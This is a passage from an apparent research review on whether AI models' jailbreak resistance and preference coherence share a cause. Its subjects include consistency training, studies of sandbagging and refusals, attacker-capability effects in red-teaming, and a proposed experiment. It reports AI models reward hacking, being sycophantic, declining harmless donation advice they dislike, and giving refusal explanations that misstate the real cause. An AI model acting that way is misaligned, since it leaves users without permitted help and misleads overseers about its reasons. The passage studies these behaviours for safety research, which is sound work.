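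Several of the methods generate a few replies, score them, and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring replies are at least as likely to show a fault as lower-scoring ones, this selection can't make the fault rarer and will usually make it more common. If higher-scoring replies are less likely to show the fault, the effect reverses. Generating more replies strengthens the effect in either case.

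For example, suppose half of a model's replies get a high score and half a low one. The model wrongly agrees with the user in 80% of the high-scoring replies and 40% of the low-scoring ones, or 60% overall. If it generates three replies, the chance that at least one has a high score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The selected reply will therefore be sycophantic

0.875 × 80% + 0.125 × 40% = 75%

of the time. If we swap the 80% and the 40%, selection lowers the rate from 60% to 45%. If the rate is 60% at both scores, selection has no effect.

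In the experiments, the last case was the most common. The rate of bad behaviour usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between high and low scores, so selection should have made little difference, yet the models changed considerably. In Llama 3.1 8B, a method in which the model scores its own replies reduced reward hacking by 22.0 points when there was only one reply to choose from, but did not reduce it when there were eight.

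Africa and Mani therefore tried training models on their most likely reply to each prompt, without any scoring or comparison. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average reductions were modest, at 7.1 and 0.8 points respectively. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, while the five methods that generate examples raised it by an average of 4.1 points.

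So much of the improvement in the first two faults seems to come from training a model on its own text rather than from consistency. Scoring and revising replies may explain the rise in sycophancy, but the evidence for this is weaker, because only one of the direct comparisons was statistically significant and most of the methods generated replies with more randomness than the simple alternative did.

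The source of the replies also mattered. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the training replies with replies from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9 points to 2.4. With replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, the reduction grew from 19.5 points to 39.0. They conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the overall mix of replies the model learns from, but they don't claim to have a full explanation.

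### Making stable behaviour more stable

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses fragile behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour, whether good or bad. Reward hacking varies by task, while sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, works the same way almost everywhere. They compared training replies from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model and found about ten times as much divergence on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is only indirect, because a difference between two models doesn't show how much one model's behaviour varies with wording.

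The comparison between base models, which only predict text, and instruction-tuned models fits the proposal better. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. It reduced reward hacking by nearly the same amount in both, 16.0 and 14.9 points. Perhaps instruction tuning had already made the model's agreement with wrong users less stable.

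Model size may also matter. Across ten runs on two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell and rose by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in every run. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, so the training doesn't remove their hacking. This would fit the proposal, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and ran each combination of model and method only once.

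Coherent preferences aren't necessarily good ones, so training that makes a model agree with users more reliably may even improve its score on a preference test.

Consistency training might also make a model less safe on a jailbreak test. Africa and Mani measured how far their models helped with forbidden requests, on a scale where lower is safer. After consistency training, the score rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113. But in one passage of their appendix they treat higher scores on the same scale as safer, so this result needs checking.

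### Training the preferences themselves

A developer could also train a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues tried this by replacing a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is better, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data and randomly assigned political parties. The share of citizens who chose outcome a over outcome b became the target p. On about four-fifths of the questions, the researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to reduce

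−p log P(a) − (1 − p) log P(b),

where P is the model's probability of giving each answer. If four of the six citizens choose a library over a park, p is 2/3, and the loss is lowest when the model picks the library two-thirds of the time. A second term kept the model's internal states on general text close to the original ones.

On questions outside the training set, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political leanings became visibly less pronounced. So training can change a model's stated preferences well beyond the pairs it has seen. No one has shown this for training on jailbreaks.

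Still, the model was trained to match the assembly's opinion, whether or not that opinion was coherent. Majority votes can form cycles, as in the example of the company board, and six votes are a noisy sample. If 55% of the simulated population preferred the library, a random panel of six would favour the park about a quarter of the time. The smaller model may have smoothed out such errors. But Mazeika and colleagues don't report whether its preferences had fewer cycles after training, or whether it resisted jailbreaks any better.

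The new preferences also didn't fully carry over to other kinds of answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire, and checked how often it named the option it ranked highest. The rate fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after training. They interpret this as the model mostly still using its utilities, but it named its top-ranked option in less than a third of cases. The model may have partly learned how to answer questions with two lettered options.

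To train for coherence itself, a developer could reward a model for making choices that fit together, whichever options it prefers. A simple way to check this is to compare the odds of its choices. If the model picks the library over the park by 4 to 1, and the park over the car park by 3 to 1, a standard utility model with equal noise predicts odds of 12 to 1 for the library over the car park, or about 92% of the time. If the model picks the library only 60% of the time, or by 1.5 to 1, the developer could penalize the difference.

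A model could avoid this penalty by choosing at random, because odds of 1 to 1 are always consistent with each other. When Dragonevskiy tried to train small models to have coherent beliefs, half the runs similarly collapsed into uninformative answers. A developer would therefore need a second target to keep the choices decisive, and would have to decide where those choices should come from.

The penalty also doesn't refer to restricted content, so the training wouldn't directly push the model to refuse. If a model trained this way on harmless choices also became harder to jailbreak, the improvement couldn't come from practice at refusing, and coherence would be a plausible cause.

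## Do refusals and measured preferences move together?

If jailbreak tests and preference tests measured the same trait, a model's preferences should help predict what it refuses, and models with more coherent preferences should be harder to jailbreak. Researchers have found that preferences predict some refusals of harmless requests. They have not yet established whether models with more coherent preferences are harder to jailbreak, and the attack success rate is a poor tool for finding out.

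### Refusing to give advice about donations

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five leading models from two unnamed companies. They wanted to know whether a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, for reasons of its own, which would require its preferences to affect its behaviour.

Each model was asked to choose between the two recipients in every possible pair drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, 2,556 pairs in all. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

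In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The model's advice correlated with its preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. But this question is very similar to asking the model which recipient it prefers. The prompt also included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

Models often declined to advise, so the researchers repeated each question until they got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models took more attempts when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Refusals were especially common when both recipients ranked low.

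This is some evidence that refusals express preferences, but the requests were harmless and nobody was attacking the model. A habit of avoiding controversy could also produce the correlation, because a divisive recipient might both rank low and make the model reluctant to advise. The reasons the models gave are consistent with that explanation. In three of the models, appeals to neutrality made up 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients, and only 1% to 2% of those involving the most-preferred quarter.

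The link was also much less consistent when the donation was a side effect of another task. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models never refused. Of the other three, all from the same company, one refused more often for recipients it ranked low (a correlation of 0.69), one refused more often for recipients it ranked high (−0.54), and one showed no clear pattern. Some refusals cited a rule against cheating even where the overall pattern suggested the recipient was the reason, so a model's explanation of a refusal isn't a reliable guide to its cause.

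Preferences had little effect on how well the models did the task. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient stood to benefit, by less than a percentage point, and one showed the opposite pattern. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026) may conflict with these results, because it reports that how long models persist in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives it. Persistence may be more sensitive to preferences than accuracy is.

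### Do models work harder for rewards they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more controlled test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

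Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the texts without seeing the outcomes.

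The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The win rates below leave out ties, so 50% means no effect.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| "World-class" writer, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Exhortation to do well, against none | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
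| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The models could evidently write better when the prompt urged them to, and the judges could tell. Offering a preferred reward didn't improve their work, even when the gap in utility between rewards was larger. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

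The judges called more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons a tie, so a very small effect could still exist. But a model's ranking can predict its choices accurately and have almost no influence on how well it writes, and it could also have no influence on whether the model resists a jailbreak.

One possible explanation is that training for helpfulness overrides other preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest this for their own weak results. A model trained to do what the user wants would try harder when the user asks for more effort, regardless of who benefits. Its preferences could still be coherent, with the user's wishes ranked above everything on the researchers' list.

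### Why did harmful causes make the writing worse?

The lower quality for harmful causes could mean that the models disliked those causes and held back, or that safety training led them to partially refuse.

Zhou and Ackerman's design can't fully separate these explanations. They chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than taking them from each model's ranking. They also removed outright refusals before the judging, so the model had complied at least in part in all the remaining texts. These essays were about 15 words shorter than the ones written for no cause, and the grant summaries were about 20 words shorter.

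The results for policies favour the safety-training explanation. Most of the models ranked a national abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty near the bottom. If strong dislike were enough to lower quality, we would expect worse writing when the reward was a policy the model ranked very low. But the researchers found no significant effect of larger utility gaps on writing quality in any of the four groups of outcomes, including policies.

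The harmful causes might still rank far below any of those policies. A better test would rank the causes and policies together, then match each harmful cause with an outcome that the model dislikes equally but that safety training doesn't cover. For example, a model might rank funding a forgery ring and demolishing a popular library equally low. If both made its writing worse, its preferences would be the likely cause. If only the forgery ring did, safety training would be the better explanation.

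### From elicited preferences to behaviour in games

Preferences may also fail to predict behaviour because the test measured the wrong ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 tests of economic preferences, ten established and five new, with how Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B behaved in three games. In each game, the model had to balance its own earnings against its partner's earnings and an effect on the environment.

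The researchers described a model's preferences with one utility function. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, it is

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The weight θ_m measures how much money matters, and θ_a, the altruism parameter, is the share of that weight that goes to the partner. The other two weights cover inequality and the environment.

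In the 15 tests, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally, giving a θ_a of around 0.5. In the games, θ_a was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also lower.

This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose that contributing a token to a shared fund costs the model 0.5 tokens overall and gives its partner 0.8. If we consider only earnings, a θ_a of 0.5 makes the contribution worth

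0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15,

so the model should contribute. If θ_a is 0.05, the same calculation gives −0.435, and the model should keep the token.

Poor planning can't fully explain the gap. Even in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models took more for themselves than the 15 tests had predicted.

However, the results were consistent across games. Abels and colleagues gave the models personas with different priorities, estimated each persona's preferences in one game, and used the estimates to predict its choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that knew the persona's instructions and assumed perfect play. The models therefore seem to have fairly stable preferences within this kind of setting, and the 15 tests partly miss them. If a preference test failed to predict jailbreak resistance, it might be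 because a model acts on different preferences when under attack.

Abels and colleagues also estimated how often a model makes a choice unrelated to its preferences, which they call a lapse. The same idea could apply to jailbreaks. Suppose a model firmly prefers refusing, but in 2% of its replies it lapses and picks at random between answering and refusing. It will answer 1% of the time, so an attacker who makes enough attempts will probably succeed at least once. The attack success rate per request would then be high even though the model's preference for refusing never changed.

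The agreement between games has limits too. Each game had only one description, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preferences would survive rewording.

### Comparing resistance and coherence across models

Slama and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman, and Abels and colleagues did not test resistance to jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues trained models against jailbreaks but didn't measure whether the models' preferences became more coherent. None of these researchers compared coherence before and after jailbreak training, or correlated coherence with resistance across models.

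The closest result may be one that Slama and colleagues cite. Chiu and colleagues (2025) linked models' value priorities, such as truthfulness and care, to their results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But this concerns which values a model ranks highest, and a model could rank care last and still have perfectly coherent preferences.

Even if someone calculated the correlation, it would be hard to interpret, because an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and measured their general capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The success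 rate of attacks on a model can therefore rise as attackers improve, even if the model hasn't changed.

Changing the attacker can also change which model looks more resistant. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each target, relating attack success to the capability gap between attacker and target. If two of these curves cross, a weak attacker might succeed on 5% of requests to model A and 10% to model B, while a strong attacker succeeds on 60% and 40% respectively. Model A would then look more resistant than model B only when tested with the weak attacker.

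General capability could also create a correlation between resistance and coherence even if neither affects the other. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable target models were usually harder to jailbreak, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.6 with both resistance and coherence. If nothing else connects the two, their correlation will be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

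A researcher could adjust for this by comparing models of similar capability. Four early Llama models make such comparisons possible because they were much more resistant than their capability would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training. If resistance reflected coherence, those models should also have had unusually coherent preferences for their capability.

### How measurement error could hide a link

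While capability can create a misleading correlation, measurement error can hide a real one. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. A reliability of 1 means that there is no random error. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

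Suppose the true correlation between resistance and coherence is 0.5, the jailbreak test has a reliability of 0.6, and the preference test has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation will be about

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32.

These reliabilities are only illustrative, but a weaker correlation takes more models to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 30 models, and for one of 0.32 it needs more than 70. Models from the same family add less evidence because they share much of their training.

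Using several attackers would help. If k attackers give equally reliable scores with unrelated errors, and each has reliability r, the reliability of their average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With three attackers and r = 0.6, the average has a reliability of about 0.82, which raises the expected correlation from 0.32 to 0.38. This formula doesn't apply if all the attackers share a blind spot, because their errors would then be correlated.

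In these examples, a real link produces a correlation of 0.32, while a link that comes entirely from capability produces one of 0.36. A modest correlation across models would therefore be weak evidence for or against a real link.

### An experiment on one model

A more informative experiment would train a single model to change its jailbreak resistance and see whether its preferences change too. This could test two hypotheses. Under the unified-agent hypothesis, refusals and choices between harmless options come from one stable set of preferences, so making refusals more consistent should also make those choices more consistent. Under the guard hypothesis, the training blocks restricted outputs without changing how the model ranks options.

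The experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose an instruction-tuned model with moderate jailbreak resistance and a measurable number of preference cycles, so that both have room to improve.
2. Make several copies. Apply a different defence to each, such as refusal training, deliberative alignment or consistency training, and leave one copy unchanged behind an external classifier.
3. Train a control copy for the same length of time on helpful replies to harmless requests.
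4. Train another copy to make choices that fit together, using only harmless options.
5. Repeat each kind of training several times with different random seeds.
6. Attack every copy with the same set of attackers, some weak and some strong, under the same budget and judge. None of these attacks should appear in the training data.
7. Test every copy's preferences on subjects unrelated to harm, such as libraries, holidays and household purchases.

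The preference tests should cover cycles, ladders of gradually improving options, and how much money a trader could extract. They should also check whether irrelevant changes in wording alter the model's choices. A separate test should measure over-refusal on ordinary requests.

The control copy matters because any further training might change a model's preferences. Suppose 6% of groups of three options form a cycle before training, and this falls to 4% after refusal training and 4.5% after helpfulness training. Refusal training would then account for only half a percentage point of the improvement.

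The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, compared with the control copy.

| Test | Unified agent | Guard | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles and ladders after jailbreak training | More coherent | No change | Training may alter general capability or shorten the model's reasoning |
| Effect of irrelevant wording on harmless choices | Smaller | No change | The model may learn to ignore wording that does matter |
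| Money a trader could extract | Less | No change | The model may simply refuse to trade |
| Over-refusal on ordinary requests | No increase | Possible increase | Training data may contain too few harmless requests |
| Attack success after coherence training on harmless choices | Lower | No change | The model may have become worse at following any complex request |
| Preferences behind an external classifier | No change | No change | The classifier may block some preference questions |

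The copy behind the classifier is a control. Its parameters are unchanged, so any change in its preference scores must come from the testing method. The copy trained for coherence tests the link in the other direction, from coherence to jailbreak resistance. If it became harder to jailbreak without any training to refuse, that result would be hard to explain under the guard hypothesis.

A result that matches the guard column wouldn't prove that the model lacks unified preferences. The model might already have ranked harmful outcomes low and only learned to recognize more disguised requests, which wouldn't change its choices between plainly described outcomes.

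The tester also needs to keep capability constant, since refusal training that shortens a model's reasoning could make its preferences look less coherent. Comparing copies with similar accuracy and amounts of reasoning would reduce this problem.

Refusals can also distort the preference scores directly. Zhou and Ackerman counted each unusable answer as half a vote for each option. Under this rule, suppose a model chooses the library over the park 90% of the time, and jailbreak training then makes it decline 40% of such questions. If it still chooses the library in 90% of the answers it does give, its recorded rate will be

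0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

The model appears to have a weaker preference for the library, although only its willingness to answer has changed.

Pressing the model to answer creates a different problem. Slama and colleagues had models begin their replies with a statement of compliance, which resembles the dictated openings that Wei and colleagues used as an attack. A copy with better jailbreak resistance might also resist this technique, so its preference score would depend partly on that resistance. Letting the model decline as a third option would help with both problems.

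The guard hypothesis mostly predicts no change, but a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If they choose one percentage point in the rate of cycles, a 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.6 points for the difference from the control would support the guard hypothesis, while an interval from −3 to 4 points would be inconclusive.
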